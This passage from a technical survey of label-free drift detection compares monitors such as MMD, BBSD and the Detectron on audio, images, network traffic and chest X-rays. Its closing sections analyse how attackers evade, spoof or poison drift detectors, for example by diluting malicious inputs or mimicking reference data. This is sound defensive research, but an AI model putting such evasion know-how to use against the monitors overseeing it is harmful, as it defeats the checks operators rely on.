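| AASIST | 5 | 5 | 78.0 | 32.28 | 0.02 | 7.1 |
| MHFA | 5 | In-the-Wild | 79.5 | 61.72 | 0.02 | 12.7 |
| MHFA | 5 | 2019 | 95.1 | 54.08 | 0.85 | 2.6 |
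| AASIST | 5 | 2019 | 99.7 | 59.43 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

In most of these cases, the monitor stopped far more fakes than random review would have. In the last row, however, it sent almost everything to review, and random alerts at that rate would achieve about the same drop, from 59% to 0.15%.

Genuine recordings raised many of the alerts. Without drift, about 5% of each class would lie outside its own threshold, and some recordings would be ambiguous. The observed rates on ASVspoof 5 are far higher, at about 80%, even for classifiers trained on that collection. The evaluation set has different speakers from the training set, and its fakes come from different synthesis systems. Prokeš and colleagues also point to the wide range of audio codecs and recording conditions, which moved the genuine recordings away from the training reference. The thresholds may also have contributed, because they come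 from the same recordings that trained the classifier, and networks often place their training data closer to the class centres than new data of the same kind.

On ASVspoof 5, the monitor also accepted wrong decisions by the classifiers trained on the 2019 collection for 3.4% to 3.7% of recordings. Nearly all of these were genuine recordings that the classifiers had labelled as fake, because many genuine recordings had moved into the region of the known fakes.

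Adjusting the covariance changed the monitor's alert rate in different directions for different models. For AASIST, trained and tested on the 2019 collection, it lowered the rate from 28.1% to 17.9%. For MHFA, it raised the rate from 9.4% to 21.0% but reduced the share of accepted fakes from 0.94% to 0.22%.

### The share of a window that fits no known pattern

An operator can also detect drift by counting how many inputs in a window lie far from every known group. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) fits a mixture of normal distributions to the reference data and treats each component as a pattern of normal behaviour, called a regime. The drift statistic, called the unexplained mass, is the fraction of inputs in the window whose Mahalanobis distance to every regime exceeds a radius τ. To interpret an alarm, the operator can look at which inputs are unexplained and which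 regime is nearest.

The customary radius of 3 does not work in high dimensions, because the squared distance of a typical point from the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution is about d. The share of normal points outside the radius is 44% at 9 dimensions, 91% at 16 and practically 100% at 36, where clean and contaminated windows both have an unexplained mass of 1. Asadi overstates the share at 9 dimensions, writing that essentially every normal point lies outside the radius once d reaches about 9. Choosing the radius that contains 99% of normal points, which is about 4.1 in 6 dimensions and 9.7 in 64, fixes the problem. On satellite data with 36 dimensions, this change raised the probability that a contaminated window scored higher than a clean one from 50%, which is chance, to 100%.

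The statistic is particularly good at detecting a few strange inputs in a large window. In a clean window of 500 inputs, about 5 lie outside the calibrated radius, with a standard deviation of about 2. Ten foreign inputs, or 2% of the window, raise the count to about 15 if all of them lie outside. MMD responds much less. If a fraction ε of the data comes from a foreign distribution R, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{MMD}^2(P, R)$$

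so 2% contamination gives only 0.04% of the value for a window made up entirely of foreign data. The average log-likelihood of the inputs under the same mixture did equally well at 2% contamination, so the advantage comes from scoring each input against a model, and not from counting unexplained inputs as such.

The unexplained mass cannot reliably detect a change in the proportions of known regimes. When Asadi drew normal inputs in new proportions, MMD detected the change almost perfectly on all seven datasets. The unexplained mass performed at or below chance on the three datasets where the inputs clearly stayed within known regimes. BBSD would be the better choice for this type of drift, such as when an epidemic brings more X-rays of a familiar kind.

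### Detecting only harmful drift

All these detectors can raise alarms about harmless changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a shift in a feature that contains only random noise.

One way to avoid such alarms is to choose a representation that discards harmless changes. Castellani and Schmitt (2021), in *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding*, use training labels to learn such a representation, then monitor new data without labels. They report that the detector responds only to drift that affects classification. But as the example of the two switches shows, a representation that suffices for classifying the training data may discard the feature that matters after the drift.

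Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, take another approach. They train new models that match the deployed model f on familiar data but disagree with it as much as possible on the current window. If this is easy, the training data do not determine the right answers for the new inputs, and the operator has no reason to trust f there. Their test, the Detectron, has four steps:

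1. Train a model g of the same type as f to predict the known labels on the training data and to disagree with f on the current window.
2. Set aside the inputs on which g disagrees, and train another model to disagree on the rest. Continue until there are five models or no inputs are left.
3. Compute the disagreement rate, the share of the window on which at least one of the new models disagrees with f.
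4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with held-out reference samples of the same size as the window. Raise an alarm if the current window's disagreement rate exceeds the 95th percentile of the 100 reference rates.

For two classes, g can learn to disagree from flipped labels. For N classes, Ginsberg and colleagues minimise

$$\tilde\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log g_c(x)$$

where g_c(x) is the probability that g assigns to class c. The loss is smallest when g gives no probability to the label chosen by f and divides it equally among the others. With m inputs in the window, this loss has a weight of 1/(m + 1). If each correct training label earns one point, disagreeing on all 50 inputs of a window earns only 50/51 of a point, so it is never worth giving up a single correct label. This argument counts right and wrong answers, whereas the actual loss is continuous, so the priority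 is only approximate. As a safeguard, training on small windows stops if accuracy on held-out reference data falls by more than 5%.

The Detectron measures disagreement on the same inputs it used for training, so it does not have to split a small window. The reference samples go through the same training to account for disagreement caused by overfitting. Training must still be short, because models trained for too long disagree on almost everything in both the reference samples and the current window, and the difference disappears.

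In the two-switch example, a model that uses the second switch matches f on all the training data and disagrees with it on every new input. The Detectron can therefore detect a drift that BBSD cannot, if training finds such a model. In an experiment with tissue images from different hospitals, the Detectron needed only ten images to detect the drift in 97% of trials, while BBSD detected it in 16%. A variant that compares the entropy of the models' average predictions often had more power, but the disagreement rate is easier to interpret because it tracks the share of misclassified inputs.

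In the same example, suppose the correct label is the first switch, the one that f uses. Then f is still right on every input after the drift, yet another model can disagree with it on all of them. The labelled training data and the unlabelled new data are the same as in the harmful case, so no method can tell the two drifts apart without new labels. The three main experiments of Ginsberg and colleagues used drifts that lowered the model's accuracy, so they do not measure how often the test raises an alarm about a harmless drift. The test can also miss a harmful drift if f belongs to a class of models too simple to express the disagreement.

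*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) continues this line of work and aims to detect a loss of accuracy without raising an alarm for every change in the data. It argues that disagreement can do this under certain assumptions about the drift. It also addresses the computation required. With five models per round, the Detectron may need 500 short training runs for calibration, which the operator can do in advance, and up to five more for each window. The paper notes that such fine-tuning can involve a large network, and contrasts it with an earlier method that compares several output layers of one network. Once trained, that method only has to run the network on the new inputs.

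## How well the detectors work on real and simulated drift

Researchers who introduce a detector usually choose the drifts and sample sizes they test it on, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Rabanser and colleagues ran several types of detector on the same simulated drifts, and their comparison is still a useful baseline, although it predates deep kernels. They used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, set the significance level at 5%, and repeated every test on five random splits of the data.

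### Simulated drift in images

Six of the ten types of drift either added random noise to the images or rotated, moved and enlarged them, each at three strengths. A seventh replaced images with adversarial examples, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier err. An eighth removed images of a single class, and the last two combined a change in class proportions with rotated, moved and enlarged images. The drift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

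The table shows the percentage of drifts detected, averaged over all types of drift, for three sizes of the current window. Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD only up to 1,000 images because it requires so much computation.

| Representation | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities (BBSD) | KS per coordinate | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Predicted labels only (BBSD) | Chi-squared | 22 | 46 | 57 |
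| Untrained autoencoder | KS per coordinate | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43 | 61 | – |
| Raw pixels | KS per coordinate | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28 | 55 | – |
| Classifier trained on the windows (C2ST) | Binomial | 21 | 51 | 67 |

BBSD with class probabilities had the highest detection rate at every size shown. It did much worse with predicted labels alone, probably because many of the drifts made the classifier less confident without changing the label it predicted. The C2ST had to train a deep network on half of the data, and 50 current images are too few for that. With 1,000 images, its detection rate was nearly as high as that of the tests on raw pixels.

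With KS tests and 1,000 images, the raw-pixel baseline did surprisingly well, matching principal components, random projections and a trained autoencoder, which all detected 54% or 55% of the drifts. The choice of drifts may explain this. Noise and rotation change the distribution of many individual pixels, and none of the ten types changes only the relation between coordinates, as happens with the two switches.

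Detection rates also differed widely between types of drift, which the averages don't show. With 10,000 images, BBSD detected the strongest noise and the medium and strong rotations in every test, the adversarial examples in 90% of tests, and the weakest noise in only 10%. Each rate comes from 30 tests (two datasets, three proportions of affected images and five splits), so 10% is three alarms, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

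BBSD was designed to detect label shift, such as the removal of images from one class, but it detected this removal in only 7% of tests with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Some of these shifts were very small. Removing a tenth of the images in one of ten classes lowers that class's share from 10% to 9.1%, and even a test on the true labels would need about 16,000 images per window to detect this with 80% power.

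The share of data affected also changed detection rates, though less than the type of drift did. With 1,000 images, BBSD detected 54% of the drifts that affected a tenth of the data, 72% of those that affected half, and 84% of those that affected all of it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may be better when only a tenth of the inputs are unusual. They also ran the detectors on undrifted data to check for false alarms, but their summary tables give only detection rates.

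### Simple tests on a fixed computing budget

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors that were each allowed roughly 10⁸ steps of computation. Tests that needed less computation could use far more data within this limit. KS tests could process 87,900 current observations, while a permutation test with MMD could process only 100.

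Tan and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no permutations. They divide the training data, the reference window and the current window into small batches. For each set of batches, they compute the distance from the training data to the reference data and the distance from the training data to the current data. They then use a t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average.

The simulated data had 100 coordinates, each with a bell-shaped distribution. In one drift, every mean rose by 0.04 standard deviations. In another, every variance rose by 5%, and in a third, every pair of coordinates acquired a correlation of 0.07. The table gives the percentage of 100 simulations in which each detector raised an alarm. Without drift, every detector raised an alarm in 3% to 6% of simulations.

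| Detector | Current observations | Mean | Variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS per coordinate | 87,900 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| MMD, batches | 10,000 | 99 | 17 | 97 |
| MMD, permutations | 100 | 16 | 7 | 14 |
| Wasserstein, batches | 5,000 | 11 | 100 | 10 |
| Wasserstein, permutations | 76 | 5 | 60 | 39 |
| Kullback-Leibler, batches | 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 100 |

(The paper's formulas for the last two drifts also set every mean to 1. The KS tests would have detected that at once, so the simulations must have used means of 0.)

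KS tests did best on the change in means, and not only because they had more data. In a second experiment, where every detector had the same 5,000 current observations, KS tests detected a 0.03 rise in the means in 87% of simulations, compared with 48% for batched MMD.

As expected, the KS tests missed the new correlations, even though the change was large in one direction. A correlation of 0.07 between every pair of 100 coordinates raises the variance along their common diagonal from 1 to about 7.9. A detector that learned to project the data onto this diagonal could find the drift with little data, but Tan and colleagues did not test one.

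Small classifiers were trained on examples of past drifts to combine the p-values of the four methods. The best classifier was correct on 71% of the test cases, compared with 58% for the best single method, but its false-alarm rate was 9%, above the intended 5%. The test drifts were of the same kinds and sizes as those in training, so the experiment does not show how well the combination would detect an unfamiliar drift.

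### A subtle change in photographs

Many simulated image drifts replace one class of objects with another, and an embedding from a large pretrained network separates the two classes easily. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, built a harder benchmark called Fish-Head. It contains photographs of ten kinds of object, including a fish, the tench. The drift changes only the direction in which the heads of the fish point, from one side to the other.

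The experiments measured localisation, or how well a method finds the images affected by drift, rather than how often a detector raises an alarm. One approach is to train a model to tell the windows apart, as in a C2ST. If the model can rule out one of the two windows as the source of an image, that image is probably part of the drift. Hinder and colleagues calibrate this decision on images held out from training. They score each method by its AUROC, the probability that a random drifting image gets a higher score than a random unchanged one, so 50% is chance.

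For drifts that replaced a whole class, the experiments used 60 images per window, with 10 drifting images in total. On Fish-Head, no method did better than chance until the windows grew to 250 images, with 98 drifting images in total. With these larger windows and enough training rounds, the proposed method reached an AUROC of about 90% using decision trees.

A linear boundary could separate the embeddings of the unchanged images, the old fish and the new fish, so the embeddings contained the necessary information. Small windows held too little data to find that boundary. BBSD would probably need even more data, since a good classifier should call the fish a tench whichever way it faces. For the same reason, this drift should do little harm to the classifier.

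The new method worked best with a neural network when whole classes changed, but it worked best with decision trees on Fish-Head. The neural network version did worse on Fish-Head than an older method that used decision trees.

### A year of encrypted network traffic

Natural drift rarely comes with a record of when the distribution changed, so detection rates, false alarms and delays are hard to measure. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) even argues that concept drift detection is an ill-posed problem. Studies of natural drift usually check whether alarms coincide with known events or whether retraining after an alarm helps.

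Speed is also a practical limit. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) examined ten detectors that need no labels but evaluated only seven on its eleven real data streams, because the other three were too slow or depended on chance.

Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, tracked a classifier of encrypted traffic over a year of data from an internet backbone. The classifier identifies the service behind a connection from features such as the sizes and directions of the first packets. For each feature, their detector computes a normalised Wasserstein distance between the current day and the reference window. It then averages these distances, weighted by each feature's importance to the classifier, and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. They also tried MMD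 with various kernels but found no benefit.

Soukup and colleagues ran the detector with and without the feature weights, and with and without retraining the classifier after an alarm. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions of a class that are correct with the share of the class's members that the classifier finds.

| Feature weights | Retraining after an alarm | Alarms in the year | Mean F1 |
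|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 191 | 0.55 |
| No | No | 335 | 0.55 |
| Yes | Yes | 33 | 0.86 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 0.86 |

Without retraining, the unweighted detector raised an alarm almost every day because it kept comparing new traffic with the same week of old traffic. Retraining also put recent data into the reference window, which reduced the number of alarms. The feature weights barely affected performance once the classifier was retrained.

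The F1 scores show that retraining helped, but not that the detector chose the right days to retrain. Soukup and colleagues compared their method with a classifier that was never retrained, not with one retrained 33 times at regular intervals. Their threshold is also a fixed distance rather than a significance level, so it sets no limit on the false alarm rate.

Some alarms had plausible causes. In March, a change in the network's monitoring equipment altered most classes of traffic, and several retrainings followed. Later drifts recurred every few months, mainly in the sizes of the first and fourth packets and the direction of the fourth. Soukup and colleagues attribute these drifts to regular changes in the certificates that servers send when a connection opens.

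The link between drift and performance was weaker in other periods. At weekends the drift measure rose, sometimes almost to the threshold, but the classifier's performance changed little. From May to July, performance declined between alarms without a comparable rise in the measure.

Removing the 28 most frequently drifting classes raised the mean F1 score to 0.91, but the number of alarms also rose from 33 to 53. A system can therefore perform better while producing more alarms, particularly if every alarm leads to retraining.

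### Chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a natural drift with a known start date, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a group of Canadian hospitals. From March 2020, COVID-19 brought a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage, while fewer patients came in with other diseases.

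The main detector combined the compressed vector from an autoencoder with the 14 outputs of a diagnostic classifier, and used MMD to compare two windows of 500 images each. Each window's images came from a period of about 30 days, with another 30 days between the two periods. The detector detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay.

This design makes some delay unavoidable because a 30-day window contains few images from the pandemic at first. When patient numbers fell, the windows also had to cover more time to reach 500 images. The reference window moved forward too, so a lasting change would eventually appear in both windows and the alarm would stop. The p-values were not corrected for repeated testing, and one event is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

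Kore and colleagues then simulated changes in the patient population by replacing part of the current window with patients from one group, using 4,000 images per window. Replacing 5% of the window with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. This is partly because young adults made up only 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the window raised their share by almost 5 percentage points. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, so the same replacement would raise their share by only 2 points. Even so, their share had to rise by about 11 points before the detector raised an alarm.

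Rarity doesn't fully explain why the detector is more sensitive to increases in some groups than in others. It was more sensitive to an increase in inpatients, who made up 57% of patients, than to an increase in outpatients, who made up 19%. Kore and colleagues warn that a detector may therefore protect some groups less well than others. This matters for monitoring medical products after approval. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) lists over-represented ethnic groups and poorer image quality among the shifts that could occur at that stage.

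Window size had a large effect. With 4,000 images per window, the detector raised an alarm when 40% of the current window was replaced with images of male patients. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when 50% were replaced. The pandemic must have changed the images much more than these replacements did, since 500 images were enough to detect it. A large hospital can collect 4,000 new X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

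Detectors that need labels, such as a correct diagnosis, can take longer to detect drift because they have to wait for those labels. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* compares the delay and false alarms of detectors that track a model's errors with those of detectors that track the data. *What Changed?* (2026) measures the effect of late labels. Labels that arrived 1,000 inputs late delayed the detection of real drift from 1,300 inputs to 2,300, and labels that arrived 2,000 inputs late delayed it to 3,300. Late labels did not affect the detection of changes in the inputs alone, and there were no false alarms.

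### Alarms about harmless drift

Even the original split of MNIST into training and test images triggers an alarm, although researchers usually treat the two sets as samples from the same distribution. Rabanser and colleagues traced much of the difference to the digit six. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The detected difference is real, but it did not harm the classifier.

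Rabanser and colleagues found the same with COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. They took the reference images from one half of the full rotation and the current images from the other half. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier remained as accurate as before. When they mixed all the angles at random, the tests detected no drift.

One suggested way to tell harmful drift from harmless drift is to label a small number of current images. The classifier from a classifier two-sample test (C2ST) picks out the least typical images, and an expert labels them. If the deployed model gets many of them wrong, the drift is probably harmful. The number of labels needed was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the full sample. But an expert still has to be available, and the selected images may be harder than the rest, so the model's accuracy on them can't be taken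 as its accuracy on the whole window.

In the study of COVID-19, the classifier's average AUROC stayed stable through the first wave. AUROC is the probability that an X-ray with a given finding gets a higher score than one without it. The average covered only the 14 findings the model could predict, and the labels came from automatic analysis of radiologists' reports. The stable score therefore does not show that the model performed well on the new disease. In the simulations of changes between hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings changed more.

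A stable score can also be misleading if the labelled sample no longer represents the patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a model every month on 90 men and 10 women. If the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the measured error is 9.2%. If the patient population changes to 90% women, the true error rises to 18.8%, but the monthly sample still gives 9.2%. A drift detector would not measure this increase, but its alarm could prompt the hospital to choose a new sample.

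### Which signals predict a loss of accuracy

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether alarms indicate harm. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers and 30 simulated image changes, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness. One detector compared the classifier's embeddings, reduced to 64 principal components, and another compared its outputs for five diseases. Both used a fast approximation of MMD with 200 images per window.

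The embedding detector raised an alarm for 97% of the changes and the output detector for 52%. On undrifted images, each detector raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests per classifier. The embedding detector detected 90% of the mildest changes and the output detector 45%.

Badea and colleagues then changed the embeddings in ways that could not affect the classifier's outputs. The classifier's last layer computes each output as a weighted sum of the embedding's 1,024 coordinates. If an output were simply h₁ + h₂, adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ would change the embedding but not the output. Embeddings can change in 1,013 independent directions without altering any of the classifier's 18 outputs. The embedding detector raised an alarm in all six tests of this kind, and the output detector in none.

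When an ordinary image change moved the embeddings, typically about 13% of the squared movement was in directions that affect the five outputs, compared with about 0.5% for a random movement. The other 87% had no effect on the outputs, but the embedding detector could still respond to it.

The embedding detector keeps 64 principal components, and it raised no alarm in six tests where the data changed in a direction outside them. Keeping 256 components increased the alarm rate for the image changes to 98%, but it did not make the detector better at predicting harm.

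The main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (0 or 1). For each signal, a simple model fitted on nine types of image change with one classifier predicted the loss for the tenth type with the other classifier. The shift in the average predicted probabilities gave a mean error of 0.007, about half that of a baseline that always predicted the average loss. The embedding signals did no better than this baseline.

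The ranking of the signals changed with the measure of harm. MMD on the embeddings was the best signal for losses in AUROC and F1, with errors 57% and 61% as large as the baseline's. The shift in probabilities did worse than the baseline on both. It has an advantage with the Brier score, which is also computed from the probabilities, whereas AUROC depends only on their order. Badea and colleagues treat these secondary results as descriptive because they did not formally test the differences.

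Both classifiers had an AUROC below the 0.75 that the study plan required, so the researchers repeated the experiments with two better models of different designs. The embedding detector raised an alarm for 57 of the 60 combinations of model and image change, and the output detector for 36. But when the researchers shifted the outputs directly, the output detector raised an alarm for all four of the larger shifts, which also worsened the Brier score, while the embedding detector missed all four.

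## What an attacker wants, knows and controls

The drifts in these experiments did not depend on the detector. A natural drift might happen to lie outside the 64 principal components that a detector keeps, but an attacker who knows which components those are can choose a drift that does.

### Evasion, spoofing and poisoning

In evasion, the attacker makes a real change in the data but shapes it so that the detector does not report it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), for example, Anthropic accuses three competitors of using fraudulent accounts to collect its language model's answers as training data for their own models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the requests used to collect training data with unrelated customer requests to make them harder to detect. Anthropic does not say that it uses a two-sample test, but such mixing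 would also weaken one.

In spoofing, the attacker sends data that make the detector report a change the operator need not act on. For example, an attacker could open thousands of harmless connections with odd packet sizes every night. The detector would correctly report that the traffic had changed, and the operator would waste time investigating or raise the threshold. General surveys of attacks on machine learning have no clear place for spoofing. *Wild Patterns* (2017) leaves blank the table cell for attacks that disrupt a system's normal operation through test data alone. The taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), includes inputs that increase a model's energy use or response time, but that is a different kind of disruption from spoofing.

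In poisoning, the attacker places data in the reference window or the training set to make later decisions wrong. An attacker who plans to smuggle data out of a network could start making similar connections while the operator collects the reference window, so that the later traffic would look normal. NIST notes that researchers have demonstrated poisoning against anomaly detection in network traffic.

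An attacker can also combine these aims. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes a staged drift that makes a learning system adapt to the attacker's data. The drift alarm helps poison the system by prompting it to retrain on that data.

### Drift that reacts to the model

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish adversarial drift from natural drift by three properties. Only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the deployed classifier, and its purpose is to make that classifier fail. An ageing camera darkens images whatever model the operator runs, whereas a fraudster changes tactics because of what the model blocks. (Spoofing does not fit this definition, since it need not make the classifier fail.)

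In their simulations, the attacker first sends probes to learn which inputs the classifier accepts, blending them into older malicious traffic at a rate of 5%. The attacker then generates the main attack from the accepted probes and discards any input that a copy of the classifier would be uncertain about. Discarding these inputs defeats MD3, an earlier detector by Sethi and Kantardzic that raises an alarm when more inputs than usual fall in the classifier's region of uncertainty. MD3 missed the drift in all four datasets. Average accuracy over the whole stream was 69% to 74%, about the same as with no detector. Half of the stream was legitimate, so a classifier that missed every attack could still be right half the time.

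One proposed defence trains a public classifier on half of the features and a hidden one on the other half. Only the public classifier answers requests. Suppose legitimate inputs have the features (1, 1) and malicious ones (0, 0). If the public classifier used both features, an attacker could learn by probing it to send (1, 1), an exact copy of a legitimate input. If it uses only the first, the attacker learns nothing about the second and may send (1, 0). The hidden classifier then disagrees with the public one, and a rise in disagreement triggers the alarm.

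This method detected the drift in all four datasets and, after retraining, kept average accuracy between 85% and 97%, using labels for at most 5% of the stream. However, the simulated attacker did not know about the hidden classifier, and one who did could try to evade both classifiers.

An ordinary drift detector can't tell whether a change is a reaction to the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment to find out. The method divides the range of a feature into regions, assigns a prediction to each region regardless of the input's true class, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If the number of inputs in a region rises or falls with the prediction, the predictions are influencing the data. In simulations without such influence, the method raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs, despite a significance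 level of 1%. It also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which in a fraud or malware filter would mean letting some attacks through.

Whether drift is natural or caused by an attacker affects what the operator should do after an alarm. Retraining can restore accuracy after natural drift, but an attacker can probe the new model and adapt again. Anthropic reports a similar reaction to a new model it released during one of the campaigns. The people behind the campaign redirected nearly half of their traffic to that model within 24 hours, although their purpose was to collect better answers, not to make a classifier fail.

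### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe responses. Between these extremes, *Wild Patterns* separates knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. For a drift detector, four pieces of information are most useful:

| Known to the attacker | What it allows |
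|---|---|
| The test and its threshold | Calculating how large a change can pass |
| The representation | Changing only what the representation discards |
| The reference data | Imitating normal inputs |
| The window schedule | Choosing when to send data, and how much |

Some of this information is easy to get. If the operator takes embeddings from a public pretrained network, the attacker can download the same network. An attacker without the reference data can often collect similar data and train a substitute detector on that. Even a black-box attacker usually knows what the system is for and roughly what it measures, which helps in choosing what to change. In an example from *Wild Patterns*, padding malware with code that never runs has no effect on a detector that observes only what the program does.

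Feedback is harder to get from a drift detector than from a classifier. A classifier returns an answer to every query, while a drift alarm normally goes only to the operator. The attacker may have to infer that an alarm was raised from a blocked account or a retrained model. The attacker's probes also enter the current window, where they can contribute to an alarm.

Security researchers study white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows how the detector works, because they show the worst that can happen. If a detector withstands only attackers who lack this knowledge, its security depends on its details staying secret.

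### What the attacker controls

An attacker may control what the inputs contain, when they arrive, and what share of the window they fill. The content has to serve the attacker's purpose. Disguised malware must still run, and a request meant to extract a model's knowledge must still get a useful answer. Spoofing has fewer constraints because the inputs need only look different.

The attacker's share of the traffic being tested depends on how much other traffic there is and how the operator divides it. If an attacker sends 1% of all requests but 10% of those from new accounts, its share is ten times as large in a separate test on new accounts. However, running several tests requires a correction, such as Bonferroni's, to limit false alarms. The attacker can keep its share low in each group by spreading its requests over many accounts and mixing them with ordinary ones.

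### Why the significance level gives no protection

The significance level limits alarms only when both windows come from the same distribution. Permutation tests rely on every division of the data into two windows being equally likely, which *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) calls exchangeability. This property no longer holds when an attacker chooses what goes into one of the windows.

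At the 5% level, the earlier permutation test with four values in each window raises an alarm only if all the current values are above all the reference values, or all below them. Without drift, this happens about 3% of the time. An attacker who supplies all four current values can trigger the alarm every time by sending very large numbers, or prevent it by copying typical reference values. Supplying only three large values raises the alarm rate to 20%, because the remaining normal value has a one-in-five chance of being above all four reference values.

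In a spoofing attack, the distribution of the incoming data really has changed, so the alarm is not a false alarm in the statistical sense. In evasion, the detector misses a change, and its significance level limits only false alarms. After poisoning, the reference window no longer represents normal data, so normal traffic can cause an alarm. Good results on natural drift do not show that a detector can withstand these attacks, and Rabanser and colleagues claimed no protection against worst-case attacks.

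An operator can restore a limit on alarms by deciding in advance how much corruption to tolerate. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) describes such a test by Schrab and Kim, which adds 2ε₀√(2K) to the usual threshold for MMD, where ε₀ is the tolerated fraction of corrupted inputs and K is the kernel's maximum value (1 for a Gaussian kernel). Tolerating 5% adds about 0.14 to the threshold, while an attacker who controls 5% of the inputs can raise MMD by at most 0.07. The attacker then cannot cause alarms at will, but a real attack with the same share will usually go unnoticed. If the operator tolerates corruption in half the window, no alarm is possible, because the threshold is at least as high as the largest possible MMD.

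### How a small share hides an attack

Let s be the attacker's share, P the distribution of normal inputs and A the distribution of the attacker's inputs. If the normal traffic has not changed, the current window follows

$$Q = (1 - s)P + sA, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q - P = s(A - P)$$

Every difference between the windows is therefore s times the difference between the attacker's inputs and normal ones. MMD shrinks in proportion to s, as with the contaminated windows earlier, and so does the total variation distance TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

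$$ \mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = s\,\mathrm{TV}(P, A) \le s$$

With equal windows, the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2}$$

Suppose a classifier labels every attack input "current" and everything else "reference". It labels all the reference inputs correctly but only a fraction s of the current ones, so its accuracy is ½ + s/2. If s is 10%, the accuracy is 55%.

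The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) needs about 5.4/s² held-out current inputs, and as many held-out reference inputs, to reach 95% power at the 5% significance level. This follows from setting ε = s/2 in the test's power formula.

| Attacker's share | Best accuracy | Held-out current inputs | Of which the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 540 | 54 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 2,160 | 108 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 54,000 | 540 |
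| 0.1% | 50.05% | 5.4 million | 5,400 |

By reducing the share from 10% to 1%, the attacker can send ten times as many inputs before the test is likely to detect them. But the attack becomes slower. On a service with 5,400 requests a day, 540 requests arrive in 2.4 hours and 54,000 in ten days. The table also leaves out the data for training the classifier, which would have to learn from equally rare examples.

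These figures assume a perfect classifier and attacker inputs that never resemble normal ones. If TV(P, A) is 0.2, an attacker's share of 10% raises the best accuracy to only 51%, and the test needs about 13,500 held-out current inputs.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker fixes A in advance and draws inputs from it independently, which statisticians call Huber contamination. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) contrasts this with an adaptive attacker, who sees the whole sample before deciding which part to alter. Such an attacker could cancel out chance deviations in the normal inputs. Someone who sends requests to a service usually cannot see other users' requests, so the weaker Huber model is often realistic.

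### When single inputs reveal the attack

Suppose A lies wholly outside P, so no attack input could be mistaken for a normal one. An outlier detector can then report the first attack input, which arrives after about 100 requests on average when the attack share is 1%. If the detector also flags one normal input in 1,000, about ten in eleven of its flags are still correct. A small share therefore gives little protection to an attacker whose inputs look strange individually, even though the C2ST needs 54,000 current inputs to detect the same attack.

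Even a two-sample test can do much better here if it counts the inputs that the classifier flags as attacks instead of measuring overall accuracy. If the classifier flags only attack inputs, a permutation test can compare the number of flags in each window. Five flags, all in the current window, are enough for an alarm at the 5% level. If 1% of the inputs in that window are attacks, a window of about 915 inputs has a 95% chance of containing at least five. Overall accuracy is less sensitive because it also counts the many normal inputs, which the classifier can't assign to a window.

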